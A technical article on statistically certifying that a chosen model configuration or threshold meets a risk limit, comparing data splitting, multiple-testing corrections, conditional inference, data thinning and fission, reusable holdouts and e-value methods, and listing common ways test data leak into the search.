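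Baghi says of such systems that "the decision is per input but the guarantee is not", and one of Baghi's experiments shows how much accuracy can differ between groups of patients even when the overall error is within the limit. The system looked for signs of a heart attack in electrocardiograms, and at most 10 per cent of its answers were allowed to disagree with a cardiologist's diagnosis. It answered for 71.2 per cent of 1,904 new patients, and 7.4 per cent of those answers disagreed. But while it was right for 98.5 per cent of the patients without a heart attack who got an answer, it was right for only 65.8 per cent of those with one, who most needed a correct answer.

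The remedy is to decide before testing begins on a limit for the average loss in each group that matters. If every configuration is certified to meet these limits, any random mixture of them does too, because its average loss in each group is a weighted average of theirs. The difficulty is finding enough data for each group. Baghi calculates that with α and δ both at 0.10, a group's answers can't be certified with fewer than 22 answered testing cases, even if all of them are correct.

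## What does splitting cost, and how should the data be divided?

Every case that the user spends on the search is one fewer for testing. The guarantee survives this, but power suffers. Take a safe threshold with a true risk of 0.075, and keep α at 0.10 and δ at 0.05. The chance of certifying it depends on how the user spends the 1,000 cases:

| Route | Errors allowed | Chance of certification |
|---|---|---|
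| Fixed in advance, tested on all 1,000 | 84 | 87% |
| Chosen on 500, tested on the other 500 | 38 | 58% |
| One of 20 tested on all 1,000, with a Bonferroni correction | 73 | 43.5% |

The loss from splitting is largest for configurations of middling quality. A threshold with a true risk of 0.06 almost always passes on 1,000 cases and still passes 94 per cent of the time on 500. A threshold with a true risk of 0.09 passes 28 per cent of the time on 1,000 cases and 15 per cent on 500, so it would probably have failed even without the split.

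### Splitting against correcting for every candidate

The table seems to favour splitting over Bonferroni because its 58 per cent figure for splitting assumes that the search always picks the safe threshold. Under that assumption, the comparison depends only on the number of candidates. With nine, the corrected test allows 76 errors in 1,000, and the safe threshold passes about 58 per cent of the time under either method. Correcting is at least as good as splitting with fewer candidates and worse with more. With 1,000 candidates, the corrected test allows only 64 errors, and the safe threshold passes about 10 per cent of the time.

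The search can pick the wrong threshold. Suppose the other 19 candidates have risks just above 0.10 and the errors are independent. On 500 optimisation cases, the safe threshold averages 37.5 errors, and the lowest count among the other 19 averages nearly as few. The search picks the safe threshold only 54 per cent of the time, so the chance of picking and certifying it is 0.54 × 0.58, or about 31 per cent. Bonferroni does better here, at 43.5 per cent.

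The split works better when candidates' errors are correlated. If candidates tend to err on the same cases, luck affects them alike and the real difference between them is easier to see. At a correlation of 0.5, the search picks the safe threshold about 78 per cent of the time and the split certifies it about 45 per cent of the time, roughly level with Bonferroni, whose cut-off takes no account of correlation. The split does much better than Bonferroni when most candidates are plainly bad. If the other 999 candidates have risks of 0.20 or more, the search finds the safe threshold almost every time, and the split certifies it 58 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for Bonferroni.

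Bonferroni also requires the user to list every candidate before looking at the data. Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, examined whether social scientists should register a list of hypotheses in advance or explore half of the data first. In their simulations, splitting often had more power, mostly because a list written in advance may leave out the hypothesis that matters. They advise against splitting when the sample is small because each observation is expensive to collect.

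### How the division changes the result

More optimisation data give the user a better candidate, or a better order for testing several, while more testing data make a good candidate easier to certify. The next table shows both effects for the same 20 thresholds, one with a risk of 0.075 and 19 with risks just above 0.10. The user picks the threshold with the fewest errors on the optimisation data, breaking ties at random, and tests only that one. The last column is based on a normal approximation for the search, with the same correlation assumed between every pair of thresholds.

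| Optimisation / testing cases | Errors allowed | Search picks the safe threshold (independent errors) | It passes if picked | Picked and certified (independent errors) | Picked and certified (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 800 | 65 | 29% | 77% | 22% | 34% |
| 500 / 500 | 38 | 54% | 58% | 31% | 45% |
| 800 / 200 | 12 | 71% | 26% | 18% | 24% |

An equal split is the best of the three in both cases, but small departures from it matter fairly little. With independent errors, a 400/600 split does about as well. Giving most of the data to the search is the worst choice because 200 testing cases are too few to certify a threshold this close to the limit.

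These results depend on the 19 other thresholds being hard to distinguish from the safe one. If their risks were all 0.20, 200 cases would be enough to find the safe threshold nearly every time, and the 200/800 split would certify it about 77 per cent of the time. A user who can search on older or synthetic data doesn't need to divide the 1,000 cases.

### Advice since Moran and Cox

The statistician P. A. P. Moran proposed a single-split test in 1973. Jacobovic (2021) explains the reasoning in *Simple sufficient condition for inadmissibility of Moran's single-split test*. The first part of the data shows in which direction a parameter seems to differ from its null value, and the second part is used to test only that direction. Moran hoped that this narrower test would make up for the smaller sample.

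Splitting is wasteful when a good test on the full data exists, as it does for a normal mean. If the ordinary two-sided test on all the data has 80 per cent power at the 0.05 level, using half of the data to choose a direction and the other half to test it reduces the power to about 62 per cent. Jacobovic proved that Moran's test, which splits the data in this way, is inadmissible for normal data in one or more dimensions. This means that some other test with the same error rate is never less powerful and is sometimes more powerful.

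Cox's example from 1975, with several populations of which at most one has a positive mean, is closer to certification. Cox counted a success only if the first part picked the right population and the second part gave a significant result. Because the parts are independent, the chance of success is the product of two probabilities, as in the table above. Vovk reproduces Cox's figures, including these for a true mean four standard errors above zero:

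| Populations | Level | 20% used to choose | 40% | 60% | Test on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 80% | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 54% | 64% | 53% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 60% | 79% | 82% | 95% |

With two populations, the choice is easy and 20 per cent of the data is enough to make it. The best share to use for choosing is larger with ten populations, especially when the test is lenient. Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80 per cent. The full-data alternative here is a test designed for exactly this problem, and few users searching over prompts or thresholds have anything comparable.

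The usual choice is to split the data into equal halves. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014), a review of methods for regression with very many variables, describes an equal split, and half is also the default in current software such as JAX Privacy's *jax_privacy.auditing.MultiSplit*. Half is sensible when the user knows little about the candidates, but someone with a short list of clearly different configurations should use more of the data for testing.

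Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, divide the information by adding artificial noise to every observation and choosing a model using the noisy version. For normal data with a known variance, they can then construct a second version, independent of the first, for the inference. In regression this gives shorter confidence intervals on average than splitting, because both stages use every case's explanatory variables, whereas a random half might contain few of the informative cases. Their proof of an advantage requires some splits to be more informative than others, which isn't true when a user is just averaging losses over interchangeable cases. Neufeld and colleagues note that using a share ε of such cases for selection leaves exactly 1 − ε of the statistical information for inference.

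### The p-value lottery

The second drawback of splitting, which Cox objected to, is that the answer depends on the random split. Suppose a threshold makes 75 errors in the full 1,000 cases. A random half of the cases contains 37.5 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. In about 95 per cent of splits, the testing half has between 30 and 45 errors, so the p-value can be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.25. The threshold passes in about 60 per cent of splits. Two analysts who test this threshold on the same data, each with their own random split, reach opposite verdicts about 48 per cent of the time. If each also picks a threshold on the other half of the data, they may test different thresholds.

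*Rank-transformed subsampling* (Guo and Shah, 2023) shows that such disagreement is most common when the effect is neither weak nor strong for the sample size. A larger sample therefore doesn't remove the disagreement for configurations that are still borderline at that size.

Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, found the same instability in published economics. One study of party primaries in Sierra Leone used cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and checks it on the rest, to decide which of 48 characteristics of the candidates to keep. Across random divisions of the data, the two most likely results were keeping 14 characteristics and keeping none, each with a probability above 20 per cent. In a study of job information for 890 trainees in India, the division determined whether the estimated effect on employment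 was statistically significant.

Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2009), in *P-values for high-dimensional regression*, called this a "p-value lottery". They proposed splitting the data many times, computing a p-value from each split, and combining them. In an example with 287 stretches of DNA and 195 short candidate sequences for a protein's binding site, a single split found no significant sequence, while the combined method found one.

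### Twice the median

The simplest way to combine the p-values is to double their median. This is valid for any single hypothesis fixed in advance, and the proof uses only Markov's inequality.

Let p₁, ..., p_B be the p-values from B splits of the same data, and suppose the null hypothesis is true. For a given u, let V be the share of these p-values that are at most u/2. Each p-value is valid, so each falls at or below u/2 with probability at most u/2, and the expected value of V is therefore at most u/2. If twice the median is at most u, at least half of the p-values are at most u/2, which means that V is at least 1/2. By Markov's inequality,

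P(2 × median ≤ u) ≤ P(V ≥ 1/2) ≤ (u/2) ÷ (1/2) = u.

The p-values come from overlapping halves of the same data, but the argument holds however they depend on each other, because the dependence doesn't change the expected value of V. It also works for other quantiles. The user can divide the lower-quarter point by 0.25, for example, but has to choose the quantile beforehand. Meinshausen and colleagues also give a version that searches for the best quantile above the 5 per cent point and multiplies the result by about 4 to correct for the search. In their simulations, it did better than twice the median.

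Twice the average of the p-values is also a valid p-value. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that no rule treating the p-values symmetrically can improve on the factor of 2, even when the p-values come from repeated random splits of the same data.

Doubling the median p-value can lose more power than the extra splits recover. Suppose the user tests a single threshold, fixed in advance, by doubling the median p-value over a very large number of half splits. The median must then be at most 0.025, which in effect requires no more than about 72 errors in the full 1,000 cases. A threshold with a true risk of 0.075 passes about 39 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for one split and 87 per cent for the ordinary test on all the data. An unsafe threshold at the limit passes only about 0.13 per cent of the time, so most of the 5 per cent tolerance goes unused. Guo and Shah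 report other cases in which combining p-values did worse than a single split. Their remedy uses smaller samples drawn from the data to estimate how the p-values depend on each other. This brings the error rate close to its nominal level in large samples, but gives no exact guarantee in small ones.

Vovk instead suggests using e-values, which are non-negative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An average of e-values is still an e-value, so the user can average over any number of splits without a penalty.

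### When each split picks a different configuration

In the regression problem, every split tests the same hypotheses, such as "variable 12 has no effect", and a variable that the search leaves out gets a p-value of 1 for that split. The JAX Privacy software similarly bounds the same quantity in every split, although the threshold it uses to detect privacy leaks changes. By default, it draws 100 splits, uses half of the data in each to choose the threshold, and takes the median of the resulting bounds, computed at half the usual error level.

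In certification, one split may yield threshold 7 and the next threshold 12. The median of their p-values is not a p-value for either threshold, so it does not justify certifying the one selected most often.

The user can adapt the regression method by certifying a threshold only if, in at least half of the splits, the search picks it and it then passes at level δ/2. This controls the family-wise error rate without a further correction for the 20 candidates. The search picks only one threshold in each split, so the probability that it picks an unsafe one that then passes is at most δ/2. The expected share of splits where this happens is therefore also at most δ/2. A false certificate requires that share to be at least 1/2, which has probability at most δ by Markov's inequality.

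But the rule needs the search to pick the same configuration repeatedly across splits. In the running example with independent errors, the search picks the safe threshold and that threshold passes at the stricter level in only about 24 per cent of splits on average. If two neighbouring thresholds are both safe and the search alternates between them and a third, the user may certify none of them. With settings that vary continuously, the search might never pick the same configuration twice.

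### Redrawing the split until something passes

Drawing a new split each time the test fails raises the chance of a false certificate. Suppose a single threshold has a risk of 0.10, at the edge of the null hypothesis, and the user tests it on a fresh random half of the same 1,000 cases until it passes. One split gives a false certificate 3.9 per cent of the time. Allowing up to 10 splits raises this to about 21 per cent, and allowing up to 100, which a computer can draw in well under a second, raises it to about 54 per cent. With enough attempts the threshold will almost always pass, because some half of the data contains few of the errors.

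A user who tries several splits and reports the best result is again picking the smallest of many p-values, this time over splits rather than configurations. The same thing can happen when the user has a good reason to try several. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) points out that using only one split gives no chance to see how stable the results are, but that checking several and then choosing one to report invalidates the inference.

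Combining many splits makes this kind of search harder. Ritzwoller and Romano keep adding splits until the average is so stable that two analysts' results would rarely differ by more than a chosen amount. They acknowledge that someone could still rerun the whole procedure until it gave the answer they wanted, but the answers would vary little and each attempt would take far more computation. In *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021), the usual number of splits is only 3 to 10 because the models are large and take a lot of computation. With so few splits, the combined result can still depend noticeably on which ones were drawn.

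The user can, however, re-split the optimisation data as often as they like, for instance by cross-validating the 20 thresholds on those 500 cases a hundred times. This may make the choice of threshold more stable, and it does not use the testing cases.

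## Can the same data serve both purposes after all?

Splitting the data gives the search and the test separate cases, so the search does not bias the test. Several other methods use some or all of the cases for both. To account for the search, they require a stricter cut-off or an extra assumption about the data instead of a smaller test.

### Correcting for the whole list

The most direct alternative is to use all 1,000 cases to test every configuration on a list, and correct for the length of the list. The basic form of *Learn then Test* does this. Its family-wise guarantee covers every certified configuration, so the user can then choose among them with the same data.

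The correction grows slowly as the list gets longer. Under the Bonferroni rule, a configuration is allowed 73 errors in 1,000 cases if the list has 20 entries and 52 if it has a million, which is the size of a grid with three settings and 100 values for each. A configuration with a true risk of 4 per cent would nearly always pass even the stricter test, and one with a true risk of 7.5 per cent would almost never pass it.

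The user has to list the thresholds before seeing the data. Suppose the user lists 20, sees that those near 0.62 make few errors, and adds ten more between 0.61 and 0.63. Correcting for 30 thresholds isn't enough, because the user would have added different ones if the errors had fallen elsewhere. The correction has to cover every threshold the user might have added.

Some settings vary continuously, so no finite list contains them all. A uniform bound handles this by putting an upper limit on the risk of every configuration at once. Take a classifier that abstains when its score is below a threshold, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only remove errors. For losses like this, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the probability that the measured error rate falls short of the true one by t or more at one or more thresholds is at most exp(−2nt²).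 Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for a single threshold. With 1,000 cases, the user can therefore certify every threshold that produces at most 61 errors, however many thresholds there are. The exact binomial test with a Bonferroni correction allows at least as many errors for lists of up to about 6,500 thresholds.

Most settings don't behave so neatly, and the bounds for them are weaker. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a new family of uniform bounds and compared it with testing on a grid, using 5,000 simulated cases and 1,000 settings between 0 and 1. The risk was V-shaped, with its lowest point in the middle, and neighbouring settings had strongly correlated losses. The tolerance was 0.1. With a risk limit of 0.20, Bonferroni and fixed sequence testing both certified settings as high as 0.56. Taking the highest setting with a measured risk below the limit, which guarantees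 nothing, gave 0.73. With a limit of 0.15, fixed sequence testing certified settings as high as 0.53, and with a limit of 0.10 none of the valid methods certified anything. The uniform bound certified nothing at any of the three limits.

This is one artificial example, but Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same weakness when they applied their bound to labelling objects in images. The bound was heavily conservative until the sample reached about 100,000 cases. They suggest that testing does better because a finite grid is an easier problem. For a user with a few thousand cases, a grid is probably the better choice.

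### When the wrong configuration wins

Correcting for the whole list controls the overall error rate, but not the error rate for each possible choice. In the simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, the corrected intervals contained the true value every time the right candidate won, but less than the intended 90 per cent of the time when a wrong one won. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a government that adopts whichever programme did best in a trial. If that programme is a poor one, the government is also more likely to be overconfident about how well it works.

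The same thing happens in certification. Suppose one of 20 thresholds has a true risk of 7 per cent, the other 19 have true risks just above 10 per cent, and their errors are independent. The user tests all 20 on 1,000 cases with a Bonferroni correction and deploys the one with the fewest errors if it passes. An unsafe threshold has the fewest errors in about 9 per cent of batches, and in those batches it passes about one time in six, far above the tolerance of 5 per cent.

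An equal split keeps this second figure at 3.9 per cent. But a search on only 500 cases picks an unsafe threshold much more often, in about 32 per cent of batches. The chance that the user deploys an unsafe threshold is about 1.2 per cent with the split and 1.5 per cent with the correction.

A user who cares only about that final chance has little reason to prefer one method to the other here. The conditional rate matters more to someone who has another reason to suspect that the wrong threshold was chosen, such as a colleague's results on a different data set. For that person, a certificate from the corrected test is weaker evidence than the overall guarantee suggests. Neufeld and colleagues favour conditional guarantees but concede that they can be so demanding that a test has almost no power.

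### Conditioning on the choice

The user can get a conditional guarantee without splitting the data. An ordinary p-value compares the winner's score with all the scores it could have had, but the user can compare it only with those that would have made it the winner.

Suppose several candidates each have one measurement, normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the null hypothesis is that the winner's true value is 0. The winner measures 3.0. A candidate fixed in advance would reach 3.0 with probability 0.0013. But this candidate was certain to measure more than the runner-up, because otherwise it wouldn't have won. If the measurements are independent, the user can treat the runner-up's score as a fixed number, l. The winner's measurement then follows a normal distribution with everything below l cut off, and the p-value is

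p = P(Z > 3.0) ÷ P(Z > l),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The result depends heavily on how close the contest was.

| Runner-up's measurement | p-value | 95% lower limit on the winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.0013 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.0044 | 1.23 |
| 2.0 | 0.059 | −0.19 |
| 2.9 | 0.72 | −27 |

Conditioning changes little when the winner is far ahead, but it uses up nearly all the information in the winner's measurement when the win is narrow. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that intervals of this kind are infinitely wide on average, so the lower limit of −27 is not peculiar to this example.

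Thresholds often have similar error counts. In the running example, threshold 7 made 81 errors in 1,000 cases, with an ordinary p-value of 0.023. If the runner-up made 84 errors and the errors are independent, the conditional p-value is about 0.60. Even if the runner-up made 95 errors, the conditional p-value would be about 0.081, so threshold 7 would still fail.

Errors on the same cases are usually correlated, which makes the calculation harder. Kübler and colleagues remove from the other scores the part that can be predicted from the winner's score. If the scores are jointly normal, what remains is independent of the winner's score, and the user can hold it fixed while working out where to cut off the distribution. The guarantee holds only for large samples, because the scores are only approximately normal and the correlations must be estimated from the data.

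Kübler and colleagues found that conditioning had more power than splitting, whatever the proportions of the split. They were testing whether two samples came from the same source, and they could combine several test statistics into one. When the best combination used two or more statistics, the calculation no longer needed a runner-up. Certification lacks this advantage because combining several configurations gives a new configuration.

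Conditioning also needs a selection rule that someone can write down. Picking the configuration with the fewest errors is an easy case. Statisticians have worked out the mathematics for some more complicated rules, including particular kinds of regression, clustering and decision tree, but each new rule needs its own derivation. A user who read a model's answers and chose the prompt that seemed most sensible has no rule to condition on.

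### Returning some of the search data to the test

Data carving combines data splitting with conditioning on the choice. The user chooses a configuration on one part of the data, but tests it on all the data, conditional on the choice. The test therefore also uses the information left in the first part after the choice.

Threshold 7 made 34 errors in the first 500 cases and 47 in the second 500 in an earlier example. A split uses only the 47, for a p-value of 0.36. Carving uses the total of 81 and asks how often a threshold with a risk of 0.10 would make 81 errors or fewer, given that it won on the first 500. If the runner-up made 46 errors there, threshold 7 would have won with any count up to 45. The carved p-value is then about 0.084, much lower than 0.36. If the runner-up made 36 errors, threshold 7 needed 35 or fewer to win, and the carved p-value is about 0.39. Almost nothing was left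 over from the first half in that case. (Both calculations assume that the thresholds' errors are independent.)

Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that carving has strictly more power than splitting. This holds in the long run, but carving can do slightly worse on a particular data set, as the second calculation shows. Unlike full conditioning, carving always has an untouched second part of the data to use, so its intervals don't become infinitely wide when the cases are independent and identically distributed. But like full conditioning, it requires the user to know the distribution of the test statistic given the choice, and Neufeld and colleagues say that software for this is not readily available.

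### Dividing each observation

The user can divide each measurement into two instead of dividing the cases. This helps when each candidate has only one measurement, which makes an ordinary split impossible.

Suppose a measurement Y is normal with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². The user picks a share ε for the search and draws a random number ζ, independent of Y, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ². The two parts are

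search part = εY + ζ,

test part = (1 − ε)Y − ζ.

They add up to Y. Their means are εμ and (1 − ε)μ, so both carry information about μ. The variance of the search part is ε²σ² + ε(1 − ε)σ² = εσ², and by the same steps the variance of the test part is (1 − ε)σ². Their covariance is

ε(1 − ε)σ² − ε(1 − ε)σ² = 0.

The first term comes from Y, which both parts share, and the second comes from ζ, which enters them with opposite signs. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the user can search on one part in any way and run an ordinary test on the other. This method is called data thinning, and ε is the share of the information used for the search.

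The cancellation works only if the user supplies the right variance. Suppose the user halves each measurement (ε = 0.5) but believes the variance is s² when it is really σ². The two parts then have a correlation of (σ² − s²)/(σ² + s²). If s² is half the true variance, the correlation is one third, and a configuration that looked good by chance in the search tends to look good in the test too.

Thinning also works for several other distributions, including Poisson and binomial counts, but it can't divide a single 0-or-1 outcome, which is what a right-or-wrong loss gives for each case. The user can thin a count of errors in 1,000 cases into two independent counts for 500 cases each. But these have the same distribution as the counts from a random split of the cases, so thinning gains nothing over splitting for the simplest kind of certification.

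Data fission is a looser version that allows the two parts to be dependent, as long as the user knows how they depend on each other. It can handle 0-or-1 outcomes. For example, the user takes the record of which cases threshold 7 got right or wrong and flips each entry with probability 0.2. The user searches with the flipped records and tests with the originals. If the true risk is 0.10, about 31 per cent of the cases marked as errors in the flipped record are real errors, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others. From these two rates, the user can work out how few errors in total would be surprising. On average, about 83 per cent of the information is left for the test.

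However, the user searched with the flipped records of all 20 thresholds. If the thresholds tend to make errors on the same cases, the other 19 records contain more information about threshold 7's errors, so the two rates are wrong. Neufeld and colleagues describe inference after fission as surprisingly difficult in general.

Neufeld and colleagues also tried these methods on real data, where the assumptions could only be approximately true. Biologists often sort cells into groups by gene activity and then use the same measurements to test which genes differ between the groups. Neufeld and colleagues did this with 1,000 blood cells of a single type, where there should have been almost no differences to find. The ordinary p-values were the furthest from what they should have been. Thinning improved them, but they were still too small, probably because the counts didn't follow the assumed distributions.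 Fission did slightly better, and full conditioning came closest, although small changes in how they assembled the data made it much worse.

With 1,999 cells of two known types, the ordinary test flagged 800 of 1,000 genes and the other methods flagged between 644 and 714. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a longer list could reflect either more power or false discoveries caused by a wrong assumption, and that the data can't show which. An ordinary split of independent cases avoids this uncertainty because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

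### Limiting what the user can learn

The methods so far let the user see the data and adjust the test. Another approach keeps the testing data hidden and controls the answers the user gets from it.

The answers matter because a user can overfit to the testing cases without seeing them. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new cases. A user writes 501 classifiers that guess at random and asks only for the accuracy of each on the same 1,000 testing cases. The user then reverses the predictions of every classifier that scored below 50 per cent and takes a majority vote of all 501. After the reversals, the classifiers are right on about 51.3 per cent of the testing cases on average, purely by luck. The majority vote is right on about 71 per cent of the testing cases, but still on only 50 per cent of new cases.

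Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout to prevent this. It stands between the user and the testing data (the "holdout"). The user submits any quantity that has a value from 0 to 1 on each case, such as the loss of a configuration, and the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Compute the average on the training data, which the user can see, and on the holdout.
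2. If the two averages are close, within a tolerance that includes some random noise, confirm this and reveal nothing else.
3. If they are not close, return the holdout average with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget of such answers.

In the coin-toss example, a random classifier scores about 50 per cent on both data sets. The user would nearly always learn only that the two figures agree, and so could not tell which classifiers to reverse. Dwork and colleagues used an experiment on synthetic data to show the danger of an ordinary holdout and how their algorithm avoids it. They modelled it on a simulation by the statistician David Freedman, who picked out promising variables, fitted a regression to them on the same data, and found "significant" relationships where none existed.

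The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a way of adding noise so that no answer depends much on any single case. This prevents the user from fitting a configuration to individual cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the user overfits is at most quadratic in that size. The restriction is important because proofs they cite show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can answer more than quadratically many questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution and chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

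These results describe how the number of questions grows, but a user with 500 cases can't use them to work out how many questions are safe. The noise also has to be small compared with the margin the user hopes to certify, which is only two or three percentage points in the running example.

Dwork and colleagues' second method, which limits the length of the answers instead of adding noise, is easier to apply to certification. If everything the user has learned from the testing data fits into k yes-or-no answers, those answers can lead the user to at most 2^k different configurations to test next. Correcting for all of them keeps the guarantee. After five such answers, the cut-off for a final test on 1,000 cases would be δ/32, which allows 72 errors instead of 84.

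A user who hears only "pass" or "fail", and who stops at the first pass, can do much better than this. Such a user reaches the tenth attempt only by failing the first nine, so the testing data can't affect which configuration comes tenth. The sequence of attempts is therefore in effect a fixed list, even if the user invents each configuration only after the last one has failed. With at most 20 attempts, the user can test each one at the level δ/20 and allow 73 errors, as for a list of 20 written in advance. This requires someone else, or a piece of software, to hold the testing data and never reveal the error counts. A user who learns that the last attempt made 75 errors could use that figure to choose the next one, and the list would no longer be fixed.

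### Testing as the cases arrive

Ordinary p-values require the number of testing cases to be fixed in advance. If each case is expensive, the user may prefer to test a few at a time, drop the configurations that do badly and stop as soon as one has clearly passed. E-values, which Vovk suggested for combining splits, allow this.

An e-process is a nonnegative running score for a configuration. If the configuration is unsafe, the expected score when the user stops is at most 1, whatever stopping rule the user follows, even one that depends on everything seen so far.

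Farzaneh and Simeone build the score as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the configuration is safe. After each case, the wealth changes by

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + μ(α − loss)),

where μ is the size of the bet. It must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − α), or about 1.11 when α is 0.10, to keep the wealth from going negative.

Suppose the wealth is 12 and μ is 0.5. A correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05, to 12.6. An error multiplies it by 0.55, to 6.6. If the true risk is exactly 0.10, the expected wealth after the case is 0.9 × 12.6 + 0.1 × 6.6 = 12, so the bet is fair. If the risk is higher, the gambler loses on average.

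The user can certify the configuration as soon as its wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 here. If the configuration is unsafe and the user stops when the wealth first reaches 20 or the cases run out, the expected wealth at that point is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the wealth has reached 20 is then at most 1/20. For a list of 20 configurations, a Bonferroni correction raises the target to 400.

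The size of the bet affects only the power. With μ at 0.5, a configuration needs 62 correct answers in a row for its wealth to reach 20. With μ close to its maximum, it needs only 29, the same number as in the exact binomial test, but a single error wipes out almost all of the wealth. For a threshold with a true risk of 0.075, the best fixed bet is about 0.28. With that bet, the wealth reaches 20 within 1,000 cases roughly three-quarters of the time. The exact test on all 1,000 cases certifies the threshold 87 per cent of the time, so the freedom to stop early reduces power somewhat. But a user who hasn't yet reached 20 can collect more cases, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

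### What the next choice may depend on

In *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, Zecchin and Simeone (2024) used e-processes to decide which configurations to test next. In each round, the user picks one or more configurations, runs them on new data and updates each one's wealth. The same new cases can be used for every configuration picked in that round. The other configurations keep the wealth they had. The user stops when enough configurations have passed or the budget runs out.

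The user can choose the configuration and the size of the bet using all past results, because those results carry no information about a new, independent case. Given the past, an unsafe configuration still has an expected multiplier of at most 1. But neither choice can depend on the case about to be scored. Suppose the user runs configurations A and B on a new case, looks at the results, and then counts the case only for a configuration that got it right. The wealth of both can then only grow, and both will eventually reach the target however bad they are.

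Farzaneh and Simeone tested this method on 20 candidate schedulers for a wireless network, with one simulated episode per round and up to 2,000 rounds. Three times out of four, the user tested the uncertified scheduler with the most wealth, and otherwise picked one at random. With control of the false discovery rate, this strategy took about 150 rounds to find half as many safe schedulers as purely random picks found in 2,000 rounds. With family-wise control, it took about 335 rounds. These results are averages over 200 runs.

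The comparison shows the benefit of concentrating on promising candidates, since both methods used e-values. It doesn't show that e-values beat an exact test on a fixed sample, and in the calculation above they don't. The method suits users for whom every test takes time or money, such as someone trying out control policies on a real robot. If 1,000 labelled cases are already available and running the model takes little time or money, stopping early saves little.

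### Reusing cases across successive choices

A user may also make several choices in a row, each affecting which cases matter for the next. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, worked out when a user can reuse the same calibration cases at every stage. Certification with a failure tolerance raises the same problem of reuse, but their results don't carry over to it directly because they study conformal prediction, whose guarantee averages over the calibration data.

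Suppose the first stage sets a limit on one score, and the second stage sets a limit on another score using only the cases that passed the first. If the scores were fixed beforehand, the user can reuse the same calibration cases for both stages, as long as the case that set the first limit is dropped before the second limit is set. The first limit equals that case's score, so the case always passes the first stage, while a new case might not. In an example with 40 calibration cases and a target of one half at each stage, a new case should pass both stages at least 25 per cent of the time. The true figure is 10/41, or 24.4 per cent, if the user keeps the case that set the limit, and 11/41, or 26.8 per cent, if the user drops it, so the guarantee holds only when the case is dropped.

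The problem is much worse if the user refits the second score after looking at the calibration cases. The new score can then give those cases unusually low values, and a limit based on them will be too low for new cases. Yang and colleagues show that each reused case can lower the limit by one place in the ranking. Suppose a user sets the usual 90 per cent limit at the 108th smallest of 119 scores. If 20 of those cases are reused and 99 are fresh, the limit may cover only 88 per cent of new cases. If 99 are reused and 20 are fresh, it may cover only 43 per cent. With no fresh cases, no finite limit is safe. These are worst cases, and coverage would fall less if the score hardly changed when refitted.

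Their remedy is to draw a fresh batch of calibration cases after every refit and allow reuse between refits. In a simulated supply chain with three levels of stock, fresh batches at each stage gave 81.98 per cent coverage against a target of 81.82 per cent, at an average cost 5.5 per cent below that of a Bonferroni correction. The drawback is that the user needs enough cases for all the batches combined, whereas fixed scores require only enough for the most demanding stage.

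All of these methods still need test cases that represent the cases the model will be used on. The table lists each method's other requirements.

| Method | What the user must fix or assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate testing data | The configuration or the order of testing, before the test | Fewer cases for the test |
| Correction for the whole list | The list, before seeing the data | A stricter cut-off for a longer list |
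| Uniform bound | A limit on how many patterns of losses the settings can produce | Often needs very large samples |
| Conditioning on the choice | A selection rule in writing, and a known distribution, usually normal | Very little power in a close contest |
| Data carving | The same as for conditioning | A difficult calculation for each selection rule |
| Data thinning | The family of distributions, and often the variance | Invalid if the assumed distribution is wrong |
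| Data fission | How the two parts depend on each other | A difficult test, and little control over how much information each part gets |
| Reusable holdout | No access to the testing data except through the algorithm | Noisy answers and a limited budget |
| Pass-or-fail answers | A maximum number of attempts, and a stop at the first pass | A stricter cut-off for more attempts |
| E-values | Choices and bets that depend only on past cases | Less power than an exact test on a sample of fixed size |
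| Reuse across stages | Scores fixed before calibration | Fresh cases after every refit |

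## How is the separation broken in practice, and how can a break be found?

The testing cases must be independent of the search, and the exact binomial test also requires each case to be an independent draw. Storing the optimisation and testing data in separate files doesn't guarantee either condition. Teams break these conditions in several ways, often without noticing.

| What happens | Mechanism | Effect on the measured error |
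|---|---|---|
| Copies of a case sit in both files | The luck that won the search repeats in the test | Too low |
| The model saw testing cases in training | It has already learned the answers | Too low |
| Someone fits a scoring model or a label rule to the testing cases | The fit absorbs some of their errors | Too low |
| Someone balances the halves so that a candidate errs equally often in each | A low count in one half guarantees a low count in the other | Too low for the winner |
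| Many testing cases come from one document or patient | Errors arrive in groups | Right on average, but more variable than the test assumes |
| Someone sends the hard cases to the testing file | The test is harder than normal use | Too high, which costs only power |

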